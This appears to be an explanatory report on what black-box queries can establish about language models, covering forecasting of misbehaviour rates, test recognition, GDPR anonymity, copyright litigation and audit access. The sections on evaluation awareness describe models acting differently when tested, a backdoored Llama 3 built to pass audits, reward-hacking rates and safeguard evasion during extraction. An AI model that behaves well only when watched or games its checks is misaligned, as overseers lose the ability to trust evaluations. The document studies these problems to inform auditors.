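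In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often models write extremely long answers. Their method needs only text and approaches the rare event in stages. For example, a tester might send 100 random prompts and find that the longest tenth of the answers exceed 2,000 tokens. The tester then makes small random changes to the ten prompts that produced those answers, keeping only variants whose answers still exceed 2,000 tokens. If a fifth of the resulting answers exceed 10,000 tokens, the estimated rate of such answers is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%.

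This worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models, with as few as 200 queries. But the prompts are strings of tokens that a program generates with the help of another language model, and they may not resemble anything a user would write. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI instead take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, they run the same check on real traffic.

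The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. The researchers suspect that their largest errors arose mainly because they generated the simulated replies with a different sampling pipeline from the one that serves real users, a problem they have since addressed. Overall, the forecasts did not beat the much simpler method of assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did beat it in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, the cases where a forecast is most useful.

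An outsider can use the same method with public conversations. With 100,000 conversations from the 2023–2024 WildChat collection, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent traffic. If such a test finds nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.003% on the failure rate, but only for conversations like those in WildChat. Catastrophic failures could be far rarer. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

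### Models that recognize tests

All these calculations assume that the test is a sample of real use. A model that can recognize a test might behave differently in it, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can bias the results in either direction. The model may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences.

Tests are easy to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9–100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, and 5.38% of those from real traffic. It often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. These figures measure what the model can recognize when asked, not what it takes into account while answering. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 1.2–26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real traffic.

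Evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test, and more when researchers removed such reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between contexts, and a finding that reasoning about being tested has little effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which examined 37 open models, concludes that detecting a test and acting differently in it can diverge substantially. A tester therefore has to measure the change in behaviour directly, for instance by making the same request in an exam format and in an ordinary conversation.

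According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often produced statements that it was being tested.

More queries don't help if the model recognizes all of them as tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal argument for this limit. It also presents a modified Llama 3 that follows one policy when it sees explicit signs of an evaluation and another when it doesn't. Standard black-box audits could not distinguish this model from a well-behaved one. Its creators built it to behave this way, so it shows that such a model is possible but not that one would arise by itself. More realistic queries partly help. In the simulated conversations used by Williams and colleagues, every measure of test recognition was within a factor of 2.6 of its value on real traffic.

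### Different treatment for auditors, and later changes

A provider could also make the distinction outside the model. If it recognized the auditor's account, it could send those queries to a different model or filter them more strictly. The auditor would then have a sound statistical limit for a system nobody else uses, and no number of queries through that account would reveal the problem.

An auditor can guard against this by sending the same questions from ordinary customer accounts. Questions near the edge of a model's knowledge, like those used to audit relays, would help show whether the same model is answering. A difference would not prove deception, since providers may release new versions to some customers before others. Thousands of unusual questions from one account could reveal the audit, so the auditor would need to spread them over several accounts and mix them with everyday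 requests.

The provider may also change the system after an honest audit. At the average rate Chauvin and colleagues measured, an endpoint has about a 58% chance of changing within a year, though the rate for a developer's own service may be quite different.

The rates can change even without a new model. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation during a single model's deployment than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation.

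Repeating the test every day only partly addresses the problem that a provider can change the model. If a team sends 100 fresh random queries a day for 30 days and none of the 3,000 produces an address, it can put an upper limit of 0.1% on the average rate over that month. But if the provider changed the model yesterday, only the latest 100 queries tested the new version, and the upper limit for that version is 3%.

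## What regulators, courts and deployers can rest on query evidence

A company choosing a customer-service chatbot may be content to know that 3,000 test queries produced no private addresses. A privacy authority has to consider every person in the training data, and a court has to consider one particular work. The table matches four common claims with the best evidence queries can provide.

| Claim | Best query evidence | What else is needed |
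|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on this text | A random canary that the model favours, or a long reproduction that no matched control equals | Training records or an admission, if the owner has neither |
| The model can reproduce this work | Long, near-verbatim output from a short prompt, with web search off | A log of every attempt, including the failures |
| Nobody can extract personal data from the model | Failed attempts on the people whose details are most exposed | The training data, to find those people, and the weights, to search without filters |
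| The model lacks a dangerous skill | Failure by skilled testers after fine-tuning, on a version without refusals | Proof that the same testers find the skill in models that have it |

One long reproduction can establish that a model is able to reproduce a work. The last column matters most for claims that personal data or a dangerous skill is absent, because no number of failed attempts can establish that.

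### Whether a model is anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data and not anonymous information, so a developer gains a great deal by showing that its model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national privacy authorities, explained how to judge such a claim in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and authorities must decide case by case. Two likelihoods have to be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training:

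- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, including by methods that succeed only some of the time
- that someone could obtain the data from queries, whether or not they meant to

The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A model open to the public may therefore need more testing than one that only employees can use. Some models, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, can never pass because their purpose is to supply personal data.

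Because the standard applies to every person, average extraction rates are of little use. Suppose a tester picks 3,000 people at random from the training data, tries to extract each one's phone number and fails every time. By the rule of three, the same procedure might still work for up to 0.1% of people, which is 10,000 people if the training data contains the phone numbers of ten million. The tester would do better to focus on people whose details occur many times, since repetition makes memorization much more likely. The developer can find these people by searching its data, but an outsider can only guess, for instance by choosing people with a large web presence.

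A successful extraction is much more informative than a failed one. If the model gives a private person's correct phone number, with web search off and no part of the number in the prompt, the developer will have trouble arguing that the model is anonymous. The tester should still try the same prompts on people who cannot have been in the training data, in case the model is producing plausible numbers that are sometimes right. A wrong answer doesn't necessarily show that the model is anonymous, because the EDPB counts inaccurate data that a model infers about a person as personal data.

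The EDPB also lists membership inference among the attacks that a developer could test against, though its footnotes cite Zhang and colleagues' paper arguing that such attacks can't prove what a model was trained on. These positions can be compatible, because an outsider can't calculate a false positive rate for one person's record, but the developer knows which records it used and can measure how well an attack separates them from similar records it left out. The developer could also train reference models and run LiRA, and if the attack did no better than guessing, that would be useful evidence of anonymity. An outsider's failed membership test is much weaker evidence, because most such tests fail on ordinary training data.

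Even when testing is thorough, the EDPB says that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. In 2023, ChatGPT would have passed a simple extraction test before Nasr and colleagues found a prompt that got around its training as an assistant. The EDPB also wants authorities to consider direct access to the model and the possibility of unintended disclosure. An output filter may stop a phone number from reaching users, but it would not protect it from someone who obtained the weights.

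The authority's main evidence is therefore the developer's documentation. The EDPB suggests examining how the developer chose its sources, whether it filtered out personal data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the model. None of these is decisive alone. The authority can use queries to check the documentation. If a developer says it removed all phone numbers and the model reproduces one, the authority has reason to examine the filtering more closely.

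### Reproduced songs as evidence in Munich

Courts have so far relied on query evidence most heavily in Germany. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, simple prompts such as "What is the refrain of [song title]" were enough to make the model reproduce the lyrics. The court concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that the model itself contained them and did not require GEMA to identify where in the weights they were.

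*GEMA v. OpenAI* was a good case for query evidence because a prompt containing only a song's title gives away almost none of the lyrics. OpenAI also agreed that it had trained on the lyrics, so the court did not have to infer that from the outputs. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the decision concerns only those nine lyrics and is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

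GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, against the American music generator Suno, in a case about the melodies of six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that GEMA's prompts gave a song's title, lyrics and musical style, and that GEMA repeated some of them more than 100 times. Suno admitted that the songs were in its training data but blamed the likeness on GEMA's elaborate prompting. The court considered the prompts simple and open-ended, and held that the model and its memorized training data had determined the substance of the output. Suno can still appeal.

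The evidence against Suno seems weaker than the evidence against OpenAI. Lyrics constrain a melody's rhythm, so including them in the prompt gives the model some help. Picking the closest of 100 attempts also makes a chance likeness more probable. GEMA could estimate how much these things matter by running the same kind of prompt, 100 times each, for control songs released after Suno's training, and asking listeners who don't know which songs are the controls to judge the results. If the outputs for the new songs were rarely recognizable, Suno's objection would be weak.

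### The weaker output evidence in American cases

In two 2025 decisions, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, federal judges in California instead held that training language models on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, an exception in US law that allows some unlicensed copying. In the Suno case, the Munich court distinguished both decisions, partly because the American plaintiffs had not shown outputs that closely reproduced their works. Those plaintiffs had also not established harm to their market, and Lemley and Cooper note that the judge in *Kadrey* emphasized how little evidence there was of such harm.

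The choice of plaintiff probably made a difference. Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of the first Harry Potter book but almost none of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, so J.K. Rowling could have brought far stronger output evidence against the same company. A ruling that one group of plaintiffs failed to show copying in the outputs is therefore weak evidence about what another author could show.

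Some copyright cases don't depend on a model's outputs. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a court held in 2025 that training a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' headnotes, which summarize points of law, was not fair use. According to Lemley and Cooper, the main reason was that Ross was building a substitute for Thomson Reuters' own product. An appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Querying a model is a poor way to determine whether one product competes with another, because that depends on customers and business plans.

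Queries can still help a plaintiff early in a lawsuit. Lemley and Cooper list two decisions in which New York judges let claims against OpenAI go forward over specific outputs similar to the plaintiffs' works. In a third case, a California judge dismissed the claim that every output of a model infringes the copyright in everything it was trained on. A plaintiff whose claim survives can usually demand documents from the other side, including training records. For a newspaper in the *Courier*'s position, a few hundred words of reproduced text may be most useful for getting better evidence.

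### Whether the weights are themselves a copy

If a model legally counts as a copy of a book, distributing the model may infringe the copyright even if no user sees the book's text. Courts disagree about whether models count as copies. A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of photographs owned by the agency Getty Images.

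The London and Munich courts had different evidence. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty abandoned its claims about training and outputs after accepting that there was no evidence that Stability AI trained the model in the UK. Queries could not have supplied that evidence, because a model's answers don't show where it was trained. The London court then had to decide the model's status with no remaining claim about its outputs, while the Munich court had the reproduced lyrics.

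Getty's appeal is about the law more than the evidence. Getty argues, as Tobitt (2025) reports, that something can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody made an actual copy. The Court of Appeal took up the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). If Getty's argument succeeds, extraction experiments will matter less in the UK, because a claimant might not have to show that the work is in the weights.

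No American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it memorized. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is "straightforward to extract". Lemley has represented the defendants in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though he had no clients as of July 2026. Under this prediction, some models would still be copies of some famous books, so it doesn't simply favour developers. Lemley and Cooper consider the result unsatisfying as policy.

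Under their test, courts would have to consider how many attempts an extraction took, and earlier experiments suggest where that would be difficult. Extracting the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B was straightforward, since it took only a prompt of a few words. The same model has memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code*, but even 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably extract only a small part of it. Most of that book would presumably not count as a copy under this test, although the weights encode it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a harder case because it reproduced almost all of the Harry Potter book, but only after hundreds of attempts to get past its safeguards. A court would have to decide whether those attempts count, and so whether it is judging the weights or the product with its filters.

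A guest post called *Lost in (incidental) memorization* urges courts to demand better evidence, including repeatable extraction, long sequences and measurements of token probabilities. These demands are reasonable, and methods exist to meet all of them. The post's argument about storage is less convincing. It cites an estimate that models store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters, and infers that models can't store entire works verbatim. But the text of a typical novel takes up less than one megabyte. By this estimate, a model could store a few books almost completely, even though it can't store everything it was trained on.

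### When the chatbot looks the article up

In the Munich cases, the defendants admitted that the works were in their training data. The *Courier*'s editor may not get such an admission. The Hungarian publisher Like Company had none in its case against Google. It alleged that Google had trained its Gemini models on its articles, and that the Gemini chatbot had reproduced them for users in 2023 and 2024. A Hungarian court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose advocates general give independent advice before the judges decide.

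In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), published on 3 November, Maciej Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained on the articles. He advised the court to treat the questions about training as hypothetical and not answer them. Gemini can retrieve web pages while it answers, so a close match with an article need not come from training.

The same answer may still support a different claim. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release about Advocate General Szpunar's opinion, explains that retrieving an article and reusing it in an answer can infringe the publisher's rights. In his view, this depends on whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. It also depends on whether the answer only reports the facts or reuses the article's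 wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. He considers the provider responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

On this view, the chatbot may tell people that inspectors found 14 cracked bolts in the Tarn Street bridge, but may not give them most of the *Courier*'s report in nearly the same words. The editor should therefore run every test twice, once with web search on to get evidence about whether the chatbot is substituting for the newspaper, and once with it off to get evidence about what the model memorized.

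Szpunar also suggests that a chatbot infringes the separate right to make articles available to the public when their wording is systematically recognizable in its answers. Queries are well suited to measuring how often this happens. If the editor asks 200 questions that readers might plausibly ask about recent *Courier* stories, and 60 answers recognizably reuse the wording, the true share for such questions is probably between 24% and 37%. The editor would need to choose the questions before seeing any answers and have someone else judge the copying.

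The opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun deliberating. It is also in tension with the Munich rulings. Szpunar thinks the EU's exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works, while the Munich court held that the exception does not cover works that remain memorized in the model. Until higher courts settle this, a publisher in the EU has reason to collect both kinds of evidence.

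### What regulators and auditors can ask to see

A regulator can often demand more than a customer can get. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if that information is not enough, or if it is investigating EU-wide risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. That wording seems broad enough to include fine-tuning, or a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

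The Act also requires developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. A publisher can use the summary to decide which tests are worth running. However, the Munich court held in the Suno case that meeting these duties does not settle whether the developer infringed copyright.

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo audits, and companies promised to bring in outside auditors under a White House accord of September 2026. The value of these audits depends on what the auditors can see. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When a developer gives auditors more access, it usually does so through an individual contract whose terms are rarely public, and it can influence the timing, the scope and what the auditors publish.

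Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make audits easier to compare. At higher levels, auditors take less of the company's information on trust and examine more of the company, whereas at lower levels they can draw conclusions mainly about one system.

| Level | Meaning | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | A starting point for all developers of frontier models |
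| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Stronger assurance than AAL-2 | Research and trials, since it is not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Research and trials, since it is not yet feasible |

Even the most demanding audit possible today can't rule out that a company is deceiving its auditors in some important way. An auditor who can only query the model and can't tell whether the provider treats the audit account like any other is even less able to rule this out.

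Some contributors to the proposal work for organizations that assess models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit if developers adopted it. But their best argument for wider audits is hard to dispute, because a company can cause harm with a model that it uses only internally and that outsiders cannot query. Staff interviews, records of computing use and security reviews can reveal such risks.

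Regulators should be especially careful with an audit that reports the absence of a dangerous skill. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can explain how to culture a certain pathogen. The auditors try to bring out the skill and fail. If earlier trials showed that their procedure finds the skill in 90% of models that have it, the probability that this model has it falls to about 9%. If the procedure finds it in only half of such models, the probability falls to 33%. Without such trials, the regulator can't tell which figure is nearer the truth. Even a measured detection rate may be too high if the trials used models with planted skills.

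An audit report should also state when its findings expire. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption no longer holds. For a finding based on queries, those assumptions would include that the model version, system prompt and filters have not changed.

### A procedure for deployers

A company that builds a product on someone else's model has less power than a regulator, but it controls its own data and knows how it will use the model. Privacy law may also require it to investigate. According to the EDPB, if a model contains personal data, authorities should consider whether the company deploying it made an appropriate assessment of whether the developer obtained that data lawfully. The assessment should be more detailed if the product poses greater risks, and it should cover where the data came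 from and whether a court or authority has found an infringement. The company can't answer either question by querying the model, so it should start with its contract with the developer.

Suppose the *Courier* wants a chatbot that answers questions about its archive. It plans to fine-tune a commercial model on its articles and on 5,000 letters from readers, some of which include a phone number. It could proceed as follows:

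1. Before signing, the *Courier* asks the provider for the sources of the training data, any findings against the provider, the results of extraction tests, and the exact model version on offer. It also asks for notice before any change to the model, and for a period in which both versions are available.
2. It tests the model on its own inputs. The best sample is a random selection of questions that readers have really sent, with the system prompt and search tools that the product will use. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute, because the error rates apply only to questions like the ones in the test.
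3. It writes 200 fake letters, each with a random phone number, and mixes them into the fine-tuning data as canaries. They should resemble the real letters in style and length, and should be duplicated about as often.
4. After fine-tuning, it tries to extract the fake numbers, for instance by giving the model the start of each letter and asking it to continue.
5. It repeats the tests whenever the provider announces an update or its own monitoring suggests an unannounced one.

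The canaries are texts that the *Courier*, unlike an outsider, knows the model was trained on. If it can't extract any of the 200 numbers, the rule of three puts the upper limit at 1.5% of similar letters, or 75 of the real 5,000. If it extracts 12, it should expect the same procedure to reveal the numbers in about 300 real letters. It would then do best to delete every phone number from the letters and fine-tune the original model again. Deleting the numbers before the first fine-tuning would have been simpler, but canaries also help with material that a program can't easily recognize and remove, such as a description that identifies a confidential source.

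If the chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer to 1% of questions and an update doubles that rate, the *Courier* needs to ask each version about 2,300 random questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 200 questions per version, the same change would mean about two extra bad answers, which could easily be luck, so a sample that small can reliably detect only larger changes. A small newspaper might do better to retest the few kinds of question where a mistake would do the most harm, and to have a person check a sample of answers each week.

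Many providers also promise not to train on their customers' data, and the *Courier* can partly check this too. It can put canaries, which are random numbers, in some of the documents it sends to the chatbot and look for them in the provider's later models. If a later model outputs one of the numbers without access to the documents, the number must have reached its training set, through either the provider or a leak elsewhere. If none appear, the provider may have kept its promise, or each number may have appeared too few times in the training data for the model to memorize it. The *Courier* should therefore ask for the right to an independent audit of the provider's records.
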